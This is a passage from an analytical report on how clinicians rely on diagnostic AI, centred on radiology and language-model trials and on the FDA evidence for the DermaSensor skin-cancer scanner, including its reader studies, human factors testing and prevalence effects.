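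The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own readings would have reached 0.88. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see the predictions, and only 48% of them improved. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the program's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They were more accurate when its predictions confidently ruled out a finding and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

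To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a particular prediction is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Their estimate was

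log(new odds) = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + 0.88 × log(old odds)

If the evidence is independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the program's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds should rise to 6 to 4, or 60%. With the estimated weights, she would report only about 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

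The program's predictions sometimes made radiologists less accurate. Giving the predictions too little weight cannot explain this, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains some accuracy. The model that fitted best therefore included a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

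Imagine a finding that 15% of patients have. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the program puts it at 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, she might take the prediction as support for her suspicion. But for an X-ray with a shadow like this one, 30% may be unusually low, in which case she should lower her estimate. The researchers calculated that treating the two opinions as independent would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the prediction increased their average error by about four percentage points.

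The researchers concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the software, not both. For one finding, they calculated that the program should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the program's prediction. The calculation considers one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read X-rays the same way if they knew that the program was deciding the easy cases.

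### Which radiologists gain

Even when software has almost no effect on average, its effect can differ greatly between clinicians. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same project on 15 diagnostic tasks. On a 100-point scale of error, the software's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Without the software, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change some radiologists' ranking among their colleagues.

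Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from the software, and neither did their skill. Weaker readers appeared to gain more when skill and improvement were measured on the same cases, but a radiologist who happens to do badly on her unaided cases will probably do better next time, with or without software. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate cases, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

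The program's error was a better predictor. Predictions within 20 points of the correct probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. The very bad predictions affected only 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 for the good ones. So radiologists who generally gave the program too little weight could still follow some of its worst mistakes. The same group of people, and often the same person, can rely on a program too little in some cases and too much in others.

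Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, the gap between how confident a radiologist is and how often she is right. With the software, accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others who were equally accurate, by about 0.5 points for each standard deviation in calibration, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others who were equally well calibrated. Skill may therefore matter after all, but its effect is hard to see when some of the less accurate radiologists don't know how often they are wrong.

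### Physicians with language models

The gap can be wider when software suggests diagnoses in words. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

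Some of this gap may come from the prompts and the scoring rather than from doctors rejecting good advice. The researchers carefully developed the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, but the physicians wrote their own and so may never have seen the answers that earned 92%. The scoring also gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model can produce such lists in seconds, but a doctor with about nine minutes per case might leave some of the evidence out. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test any of the explanations its authors proposed.

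Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician. It analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and commented on the disagreements. Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they wrote their own answers first, compared with 75% using conventional sources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group with AI. The model scored no higher alone than in the earlier trial, so better presentation of its advice probably explains much of the doctors' improvement, though these participants were also more used to generative AI.

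When the doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. But the doctors' answers also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. A second read is meant to protect the clinician's independence, but a language model that receives the clinician's answers can lose its own independence, which can create shared blind spots that neither would have had alone.

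A trial from June 2026 comes closest to measuring the terms of the formula. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, for up to three possible diagnoses in each of several complex cases. One group then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise its answers. In 178 responses, the first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers, but under-reliance left the other 93 uncorrected. Over-reliance did almost no harm in this trial, since of the 69 first answers that were right, participants abandoned only one after a wrong suggestion.

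| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The group with GPT-5 got only 25.4% of its first answers right, compared with 37.2% for the group without it. Perhaps participants who knew a suggestion was coming put less work into the first attempt. If so, comparing their answers before and after the suggestion exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate. The low error rate after wrong suggestions is also partly because GPT-5 gave few of them. The experiments with planted errors are better evidence of what happens when the software is wrong.

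Results vary with the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), also by Goh and colleagues, was a trial of decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians in that trial by 6.5 percentage points, and each case took about two minutes longer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised experiment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it.

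### Results pooled across many experiments

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were typical of decision tasks, where both the human and the AI give a complete answer and the human usually has the final say, as in diagnosis with an adjunctive device. The losses were substantial when the AI alone was better than the human alone.

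The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), includes many more experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.23 in 2024, so better models have not closed the gap. The gap may have widened, but the mix of experiments has changed too much to be sure. Results differed greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one medical device.

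The formula predicts that clinicians who cannot tell good output from bad will be less accurate with the software than the better of the two would be alone. In cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% with AI and specificity from 82% to 87%, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that readers can tell good output from bad to some extent, or that the software was better than they were both on cases with cancer and on cases without it.

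### Why clinicians reject correct output

One possible reason is that clinicians distrust software. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated its probability, and then saw a positive or negative test result. Half were told the result came from an AI tool, and the other half that it came from a dipstick, the familiar urine test. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so the doctors should have responded to them in the same way.

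The dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI tool changed them by 41% less. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI tool, and 7% largely ignored the dipstick. Doctors who were sceptical of the tool or concerned about its lack of transparency were more likely to ignore it. The tool was hypothetical, so these doctors distrusted it without ever having seen it make a mistake.

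Seeing the software make mistakes may add to clinicians' distrust. Agarwal and colleagues compare their findings to a 2015 psychology paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Neither this finding nor the drop in trust in Rainey and colleagues' experiment shows how trust changes over months in a clinic, where doctors often don't learn whether the software was right.

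Frequent false alarms give clinicians a better reason to ignore a warning. Suppose the invented figures from the table above applied to 20 malignant and 80 benign lesions. The doctor thinks 40 of the 100 are benign, but 4 of those 40 are cancers, or 10%. The software flags about 33 of the 40, and just under 4 of these are cancers, or 12%. A warning raises the probability of cancer only from 10% to 12% because the software also flags most benign lesions. A doctor who pays little attention to it is responding fairly accurately to weak evidence, although she will count as under-relying whenever the lesion turns out to be malignant. An all-clear is much stronger evidence, since it lowers the probability to about 3%.

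This argument rests on arithmetic, and there is little evidence that false alarms make doctors ignore later warnings. Yu and colleagues found that predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. We would expect the opposite if the radiologists had learned to discount false alarms, but the experiment was not designed to follow changes in trust over time.

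Overconfidence would also make clinicians keep wrong answers, and Martin's results on calibration are often consistent with it. But his main measure counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. When he used a measure that separates the two, more confident radiologists still gained less, but this could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates also suggest that overconfidence isn't the main problem. Radiologists who overrated their own reading would have given it a weight above 1, but the estimated weight was 0.88. The weight on the software was much further from the correct value.

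Doctors are also responsible for the final decision, and a doctor who might be sued for a missed disease has a reason to reject a reassuring result. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the program's. Instead, radiologists lowered their estimates when the program confidently ruled a finding out. However, they were reading old cases and faced no legal risk. The Danish doctors gave too little weight to negative AI results and prescribed more antibiotics after them than after negative dipsticks. They were equally responsible for the decision in both groups, but a doctor may find it easier to defend a decision based on a standard test.

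Responsibility does not explain well why doctors ignore correct warnings, because legal worries push them to follow warnings up, as two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said. Distrust of an unfamiliar source has the strongest support of the four explanations, because Huang and colleagues changed only the source and the doctors' behaviour changed.

### When a clinician should overrule the software

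A clinician has good reason to overrule the software's output when she knows something relevant that the software did not use. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one the doctor has to consider cancer more seriously. The program in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment analysed only the X-ray, so it could not take a cough into account. Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, whereas giving them the program's predictions produced no significant improvement.

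Information that a clinician adds must be both relevant and new to the software to improve on the software's result. Huang and colleagues showed some doctors an AI result and a dipstick result, and told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These doctors changed their estimates almost as much as others who were told that the two results were independent. A doctor might similarly overrule a program because of a risk factor that the program has already taken into account.

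A clinician can also agree with the software about the probability of disease but make a different decision. The median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. Someone who considers a missed melanoma 20 times as bad as a needless referral should refer patients at a much lower probability of cancer, regardless of the manufacturer's threshold.

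How strong the extra information must be depends on the output it contradicts. With the invented figures above, the all-clear appears for 5% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones, so it cuts the odds of cancer to a quarter. If the doctor knows that the mole has changed since last summer, and such a change is four times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she should be as worried as she was before considering either.

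## What do studies done before approval measure?

The manufacturer runs a standalone test to measure how often the device gives an all-clear to a patient with cancer, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to overrule one. Reader studies measure how the device's output changes clinicians' decisions. In human factors validation, people like the intended users carry out the critical tasks with the finished device to show that they can use it safely. DermaSensor's manufacturer did all three, and Innolitics' *DermaSensor* (2024) reproduces the summary in which the FDA explained why it accepted the results.

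### The scanner against the biopsy

In the main standalone study, DERM-SUCCESS, 30 primary care physicians at 18 American and 4 Australian sites enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The physicians recorded their own assessment of each lesion, scanned it without learning the result, and took a biopsy. Two to five skin pathology specialists then confirmed each diagnosis. They found 224 cancers, including severely atypical moles, which the study grouped with melanoma.

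DermaSensor flagged 214 of the 224 cancers, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and gave an all-clear to 281 of the 1,355 benign lesions, a specificity of 20.7%. The physicians' sensitivity was 83.0% and their specificity was 54.2%. The study's two main criteria for success were that the device be more sensitive than the physicians and that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. The second is easy to meet, since software that flagged 70% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. The device's total was 116% and the physicians' was 137%.

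The device looks better if the comparison doesn't depend on one threshold. Its AUC was 0.79, against 0.74 for the physicians. The FDA's summary estimates that if the physicians had referred enough patients to catch 95.5% of the cancers, their specificity would have dropped to 9.0%, less than half the device's. The FDA accepted the false alarms because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much worse than a needless referral, and because the physician is supposed to weigh the result with other information. But the physician's judgment is the weakest safeguard when the physician is unsure and most wants help. On lesions where the physicians had little confidence in their own diagnosis, their AUC was only 0.56, close to chance.

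*Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overall results and adds the predictive values. Before the scan, a lesion in this study had a 14.2% chance of being cancer. A result of "Investigate Further" raised that to 16.6%, and "Monitor" lowered it to 3.4%. "Investigate Further" is therefore weak evidence of cancer, and "Monitor" is fairly strong evidence against it, as in the invented example in the previous section.

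With each "Investigate Further" warning, the device also shows a score from 1 to 10. Cancers made up 61.3% of the lesions that scored 10 but only 3.3% of those that scored 2, about the same rate as among lesions labeled "Monitor". A doctor who reacts to every warning in the same way therefore gives some far too much weight and others too little. But when physicians rescanned lesions that had scored from 1 to 8, the device gave the same score in fewer than 37.5% of cases.

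The device's all-clear result, "Monitor", is also hard to reproduce. In a separate test with 64 lesions, at least two physicians scanned each lesion four times, twice with each of two devices. Repeat scans gave the same result 94.8% of the time for "Investigate Further" but only 46.0% of the time for "Monitor" (plus or minus about 14 points). For high-risk lesions the two scans agreed 97.1% of the time, so most of the reversals must have involved harmless ones. A doctor who distrusts an all-clear and scans again will often refer a patient with a benign mole. The FDA called the repeatability of negative results low but considered it acceptable alongside the clinical results, and the device's labelling includes the figures.

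Merry and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90.2% for melanoma in patients aged 40 or over, the group for which the FDA authorised the device. But the FDA's summary shows that this figure counts melanomas and severely atypical moles together (37 of 41). For melanoma alone, at all ages, the device detected 24 of 29 cases, or 82.8%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 64% to 94%.

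*Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study with a handheld elastic scattering spectroscopy* (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023), a second standalone study, tested the device on melanoma. Dermatologists at the study sites evaluated 440 lesions in 311 patients, according to the commentary *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*. The device found 42 of 44 melanomas and had a specificity of 32.5%, Dermatology Times reported. In DERM-SUCCESS, no dermatologists assessed the lesions in the clinic for comparison. The commentary describes the device in that study as non-inferior to dermatologists, but the 90% sensitivity it gives for them was a target taken from a literature review.

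The gap between 20.7% and 32.5% shows how much specificity depends on which lesions doctors scan. The developers had seen a similar gap while tuning the algorithm, when specificity was 20.6% for benign lesions that physicians had chosen to biopsy and 33.0% for those they had not.

In the two older skin devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, catching cancers also takes priority over avoiding false alarms. The FDA (2022) summarised their main studies for its advisory panel.

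| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Target lesions in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelaFind | 98.3% | 10.6% | 175 melanomas and other high-grade lesions |
| Nevisense | 96.6% | 34.4% | 265 melanomas |
| DermaSensor | 95.5% | 20.7% | 224 melanomas, severely atypical moles and other skin cancers |

These figures do not show which device is better, because each study used a different mix of lesions. MelaFind is for atypical moles that a dermatologist does not already believe to be melanoma. The dermatologists in its study had a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 5.6%, according to the approval summary at Innolitics, so the device's advantage was about five more benign lesions correctly left alone in every hundred. That summary gives MelaFind's own specificity as 10.8% (157 of 1,457 lesions), which differs too little from the figure above to matter here.

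In a standalone study, nobody acts on the software's output, so the study can't measure reliance. It does show how often users will encounter each kind of mistake. A doctor who scans 100 lesions a year like those in DERM-SUCCESS would see about 68 false alarms a year and one false all-clear roughly every year and a half.

### How companies choose cases, readers and endpoints

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is nonbinding guidance on reader studies of radiology software that marks suspicious areas, but DermaSensor's studies used much the same methods. The FDA usually prefers studies that compare clinicians with the software to clinicians without it. A company can run such a study on real patients in a working clinic or, if the disease is rare, on stored cases, with extra ones that show the disease or are hard to diagnose. Usually every reader judges every case, because this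 design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

The cases should come from the patients for whom the company intends the software, and should not include any that the company used to develop it. The readers should resemble the software's future users, and a handful of doctors from one clinic may not. The FDA also advises companies not to add cases because of how the software performed on them. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise fill its study with cases that its software gets right. But it also prevents researchers from adding cases that the software gets wrong, as they did in many of the experiments on over-reliance.

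When a device is very sensitive, a study has few chances to observe the most dangerous kind of over-reliance, in which a doctor accepts a false all-clear. A study with 50 cancers and software that detects 95.5% of them will contain about two false all-clears. Even if every reader had first decided to refer both patients and then changed their mind after seeing the software's result, average sensitivity would fall by only four points, and corrections on the other 48 cancers could easily hide the loss. But when the software wrongly flags four in five benign lesions, a reader study gives plenty of evidence on how doctors react to false alarms.

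The FDA recommends a measure based on the whole ROC curve, such as the area under the curve (AUC), as the main endpoint, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. Readers should state a decision, such as whether to recall the patient, so that sensitivity and specificity do not have to be inferred from their ratings. Reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside the AUC matters because the AUC can improve while the readers' decisions do not.

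The design should also match the way clinicians will use the product. For a second read, each reader sees the output immediately after giving an answer, so researchers can count how often readers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. For a concurrent read, readers judge the cases in two sessions, which the FDA wants at least four weeks apart so that readers forget the images. They see the output for half the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second. This removes the effect of order, but a reader who gives two different answers a month apart may have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the software.

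In second-read studies, readers may put less effort into their first answer because they know that help is coming, as perhaps happened in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial. The FDA suggests withholding the software's output for some randomly chosen cases and telling readers it is withheld only after they give their first answer. It also warns that readers may behave differently when they know that their decisions won't affect any patient's care.

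### Three reader studies of DermaSensor

In all three DermaSensor reader studies, primary care physicians looked at photographs of lesions and decided whether to refer the patient. The device's results came from scans made during the earlier clinical studies, so the physicians did not scan anyone themselves.

| Lesions studied | Physicians | Cancers and benign lesions | Sensitivity, unaided to aided | Specificity, unaided to aided | AUC, unaided to aided |
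|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suspicious lesions | 108 | 25 and 25 | 82.0% to 91.4% | 44.2% to 32.4% | 0.708 to 0.762 |
| Mainly pigmented lesions | 77 | 69 and 67 | 80.5% to 86.3% | 45.7% to 35.1% | 0.702 to 0.717 |
| Suspected melanoma | 118 | 50 and 50 | 73.7% to 81.8% | 44.2% to 38.6% | 0.630 to 0.671 |

With the device, the physicians referred more patients with cancer and more patients without it. In the study of all suspicious lesions, their share of correct decisions fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, even though their AUC rose. *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025), the published account of this reader study, reports that the share who were highly confident in their decision rose from 36.8% to 53.4%. This added confidence did not reflect better decisions overall, since the physicians had mostly exchanged missed cancers for unnecessary referrals.

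Detecting more cancers may still justify referring more benign lesions. If physicians behaved the same way in a clinic where 14.2% of suspicious lesions are cancers, as in DERM-SUCCESS, they would refer about 13 more cancers and 101 more benign lesions for every 1,000 lesions. That is roughly eight unnecessary referrals for each extra cancer. Many patients would accept that, although a region with few dermatologists might struggle to provide the extra appointments.

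The FDA and the published paper give the same referral figures for this study but describe its design differently. According to the FDA, physicians saw 50 lesions twice in random order, once with the device's result beside the photograph and once without. In the paper, they judged 100 cases, each "initially without, and then subsequently with, device output". The 100 cases are probably the 50 lesions counted twice, but the difference in order is harder to explain. If the FDA's description is correct, this was a concurrent read, although the FDA classifies DermaSensor as a second-read device, and some physicians saw the result for a lesion before giving their "unaided" opinion of it.

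Only about five of the 25 cancers in that study were melanomas, the most dangerous of the three cancers the device looks for. The manufacturer therefore ran the other two studies, both as second reads, to check that the device did not worsen decisions about pigmented lesions. Sensitivity for melanoma rose in both, from 68.8% to 75.4% among the pigmented lesions and from 70.2% to 79.1% in the study of suspected melanoma.

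Physicians seem to have relied less on the device when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing its result. Their sensitivity moved about 70% of the way from its unaided level to the device's in the study of all suspicious lesions, but only about 40% in the two second-read studies. These estimates hold only if the device performed as well on the photographed lesions as it did in the studies that supplied them. The lesions and physicians also differed between studies, so the comparison only weakly suggests that a concurrent display encourages more reliance.

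Seiverling, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported the study of suspected melanoma in *Enhancing Diagnostic Precision in Primary Care*. They write that specificity "did not decrease significantly, as demonstrated through the noninferiority test", but this misreads the test. A non-inferiority test is used to check whether a result is worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand, which for specificity was 20 percentage points. Passing it is good evidence that any drop was smaller than 20 points, but doesn't show whether there was a drop at all. The FDA described the same result as lower specificity that would probably lead to more needless referrals. DermaSensor's manufacturer paid Seiverling for research work on the study, and two co-authors advise the company.

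Their paper also reports physicians' diagnoses separately from their referral decisions. With the device, sensitivity rose by only 2.3 points for diagnosis but by 8.1 points for referral. Some physicians apparently referred patients while still thinking the lesion was benign. That can be a reasonable response to a warning, since a small chance of melanoma justifies an appointment. A study of diagnoses alone would have missed most of the device's influence, as in the experiment with breast imaging residents.

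### 248 corrected referrals and 49 lost ones

Because physicians in the pigmented-lesion study answered before they saw the result, the FDA could report how often they changed their minds. Physicians switched from not referring the patient to referring in 248 decisions about cancers, and gave up a correct referral in 49 others. The FDA concluded that the device was about five times as likely to correct a decision as to harm one.

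The FDA's ratio is a fair measure of whether the device leads doctors to miss more or fewer cancers, but it leaves out the benign lesions. The 77 physicians made 5,159 decisions about the 67 benign lesions, and their specificity fell by 10.6 percentage points, or about 550 additional needless referrals. Across all 69 cancers, the rise in sensitivity amounts to about 310 additional correct referrals. (The difference between 248 and 49 is only 199, so those counts probably cover only some of the cancers.) In this set of lesions, the device therefore caused more wrong decisions than it prevented. The balance would be even less favourable in a clinic, where a larger share of lesions would be benign.

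The five-to-one ratio also doesn't measure over-reliance. That rate would be the 49 lost referrals divided by the number of times a physician had decided to refer a patient with cancer and then saw "Monitor". If the device missed three of the 69 cancers, about what its sensitivity in DERM-SUCCESS would predict, the 77 physicians saw 231 false all-clears. If they had first chosen to refer in 80% of those cases, about 185 correct referrals were at risk, and physicians dropped roughly one in four. If the device missed six cancers, they dropped about one in eight. Either rate could produce the same five-to-one ratio, because the ratio also depends on how often the device misses a cancer.

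The results by skin type may include an example. Two of the melanomas were on type IV skin, which tans easily and seldom burns. The physicians' sensitivity on these two fell from 72.7% to 57.8% after they saw the device's result, a net loss of about 23 correct referrals. In DERM-SUCCESS, the device missed one of the five melanomas on type IV skin. If that melanoma was one of the two in the reader study, many physicians probably dropped a correct referral because of the device's false negative result. Two lesions are far too few to draw a conclusion about skin type, but they show how a rise in average sensitivity can hide a loss on the cancers that the device misses.

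### Thirty people and some mock lesions

In its order authorising DermaSensor, the FDA listed precision testing, human factors testing and labelling as safeguards against false results from "use error or improper device use". It did not list the reader studies, although they came closer to measuring over-reliance.

The human factors test had 30 participants, of whom 15 were primary care physicians and the rest were physician assistants, nurse practitioners and registered nurses, although the FDA authorised the device only for physicians. They practised with the device on mock lesions and answered questions about it. Observers recorded mistakes, near misses and difficulties and looked for their causes. All 30 could identify what the device is for and when not to use it, and knew not to use it as the sole basis for a diagnosis. The FDA concluded that the physicians could take recordings correctly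 without help and that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The simulation can reveal errors in handling the device, such as placing the tip half off the mole or scanning a scar, which may produce a false result however good the doctor's judgement is. But a mock lesion is neither cancerous nor benign, so no result for it can be wrong, and participants had no diagnosis of their own to abandon.

The comprehension questions do not fill this gap, because people can know that a machine is fallible and still follow it, as Skitka's students did in the simulated flying task. Seiverling and colleagues told their 118 physicians to apply their own clinical judgement consistently throughout the study, but the physicians' specificity still fell once they saw the device's result.

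A doctor can also follow the rule and still over-rely on the device. She might examine a mole, take the patient's history, judge the mole harmless, then see the result "Investigate Further" and refer the patient. She has not used the device alone, because she considered everything the label tells her to consider. But if she let the result outweigh good evidence that the mole was harmless, she over-relied on it. Over-reliance depends on how much weight she gives each piece of information, and the rule covers only which information she considers.

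A human factors test could measure automation bias if the device gave some wrong results. For example, an actor playing a patient might show each participant a photograph of a mole that has grown and started to bleed. The participant would scan a mock lesion and see the result "Monitor", and observers would record whether the participant still referred the patient. With 30 participants, the estimate would be rough. If eight of them sent the patient home, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. But the manufacturer would learn whether the problem was rare or common before selling the device, which it can't learn from 30 correct answers to a question about the label.

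## Why can accuracy in practice differ from the approved figures?

Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer no longer chooses the users, the patients or the share of patients who have cancer. The software may be more or less accurate than in the studies behind the approved figures, and clinicians may respond to its output differently. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know what the software showed for each patient, what the clinician decided and what disease the patient had. Studies of routine care often lack a record of what the software showed.

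### The same scanner with fewer cancers

Disease is usually more common in studies done before approval than in ordinary practice. In DERM-SUCCESS, the main study of the DermaSensor skin scanner, physicians biopsied every lesion, and 14.2% were malignant. A doctor who owns the scanner can check a mole without cutting the skin, so she may use it on lesions she would never have biopsied. The share of malignant lesions among those she scans might then be lower, for example 5%.

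The chance that a flagged lesion is cancer, called the positive predictive value, depends on this share, the prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The device has a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. At a prevalence of 14.2%, about 17% of its positive results would be correct (0.136 ÷ (0.136 + 0.680)). At a prevalence of 5%, about 6% would be correct (0.048 ÷ (0.048 + 0.753)).

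| Per 1,000 lesions scanned | 14.2% malignant | 5% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 136 of 142 | 48 of 50 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 680 of 858 | 753 of 950 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is cancer | 17% | 6% |
| Chance that a lesion with an all-clear is cancer | 3% | 1% |

The software is equally accurate and its warning multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.2 in both columns. But a doctor who relies on the study's figure of one cancer in every six flagged lesions will overestimate the risk almost threefold in the second column.

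When cancer is less common, using the device also leads to more needless referrals for each extra cancer caught. If doctors' sensitivity and specificity changed as they did in the reader study of all suspicious lesions, they would make about 24 more needless referrals for each extra cancer caught at 5% prevalence, compared with eight at 14.2%. This assumes that doctors would respond to warnings as they did in the study, even though at 5% prevalence there would be 16 false alarms for every correct one.

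### Which lesions doctors choose to scan

Specificity can change too, as it did between DermaSensor's two standalone studies. Dermatology Times' *DermaSensor Increases Confidence and Accuracy in Melanoma Detection* (2025) describes a study at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, of 150 dermatology clinic patients who had noticed the lesions themselves. Researchers rather than the manufacturer initiated the study, although two of them, Jaklitsch and Ferris, also co-wrote the DERM-SUCCESS reader study.

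The device's sensitivity was 100%, but its specificity was only 9.4%, less than half the figure from DERM-SUCCESS. Its AUC was still 0.79, so it separated cancers from benign lesions about as well as before, but more of the benign lesions scored above its fixed threshold. The choice of lesions probably explains this, since the dermatologists considered 59.5% of the false alarms to be high-risk lesions and treated or managed them anyway. These figures measure the software alone, so its users did not cause the lower specificity. With 150 patients, chance may also have contributed.

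Accuracy could also change with users' habits, even if the device stays the same. In the UPMC results, counting only scores from 7 to 10 as warnings gave a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 67.2%. A doctor who learns to disregard low scores would be applying roughly this threshold and would miss about one cancer in seven.

The other 2025 study that Dermatology Times describes is Seiverling and colleagues' reader study of suspected melanoma. Several of its authors had financial ties to the manufacturer. Although the physicians' specificity had fallen, 91.5% of them agreed that the device added value to their care, and 71% reported more confidence in evaluating lesions. Neither study measured what primary care physicians do with a result when the patient is in the room.

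Evidence on image-based software for melanoma has a similar gap. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, pooled 11 studies that assessed patients as they came to the clinic. AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, close to the dermatologists' 78.6% and 75.2%. The researchers work at the German Cancer Research Center, and a German state ministry funded them. Their senior author, Brinker, owns a company that develops mobile apps.

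In nine of the 11 studies, doctors had preselected lesions that were pigmented or already looked suspicious. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this to make sensitivity look higher and specificity look lower than in everyday practice, where doctors see many plainly harmless spots. The choice of software mattered at least as much. In one of the studies, by Menzies and colleagues, one algorithm detected 28 of 55 melanomas and another detected 9 of the same 55.

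Only one study, by Winkler and colleagues, reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists who used the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 91.9% and their specificity from 72.1% to 83.7%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 81.6%, so the combination found more melanomas than either did alone. The dermatologists and the software must have missed different melanomas, and the rise in specificity suggests that the dermatologists could often tell whether their own diagnosis or the software's was right. But they found just two or three more of the 38 melanomas with the software's help. They were also specialists, whereas DermaSensor is meant for family doctors.

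### Photographs and decisions that affect nobody

Doctors who judge a photograph cannot touch the lesion or compare it with the patient's other moles. In the reader study of all suspicious lesions, physicians judging photographs without the device had a specificity ten percentage points lower than the physicians in the DERM-SUCCESS clinics, with almost the same sensitivity. The photographs may explain some of this difference, but the studies also used different physicians, and half of the photographed lesions were cancers. If doctors recognise benign lesions better in the clinic, the device's false alarms could reverse more correct decisions there.

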